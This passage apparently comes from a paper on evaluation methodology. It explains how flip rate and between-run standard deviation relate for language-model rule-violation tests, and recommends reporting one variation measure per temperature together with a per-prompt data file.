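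The other objection is that readers already face too many numbers. Larsen's stability index, the flip rate, the any-of-k rate and the standard deviation all describe variation, and a paper that reported each of them at three temperatures would be hard to read. Much of this information is redundant. If v is a prompt's violation rate and all answers are independent, then for a test with n prompts

flip rate between two runs = 2 × average of v(1 − v)

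variance of the score between runs = average of v(1 − v) / n

so either number gives the other. Of the two models from the first section that both break the rule 10% of the time, the one with mixed outcomes has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, and the one that always fails on the same prompts has a standard deviation of zero.

The standard deviation helps distinguish failures that occur together from scattered ones, which a flip rate alone wouldn't do. With 100 independent prompts, it can't exceed 5 points, so a larger figure would suggest a collapsed run like Prejzner's.

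For most tests, it should be enough for the main text to give the average violation rate and one measure of variation at each temperature. The flip rate is the easier of the two to understand, and two samples per prompt are enough to estimate it. A data file could list the number of violations, obedient answers and broken outputs for every prompt, run and temperature. Publishing it would take little effort, and readers who prefer another measure could calculate it from the file.
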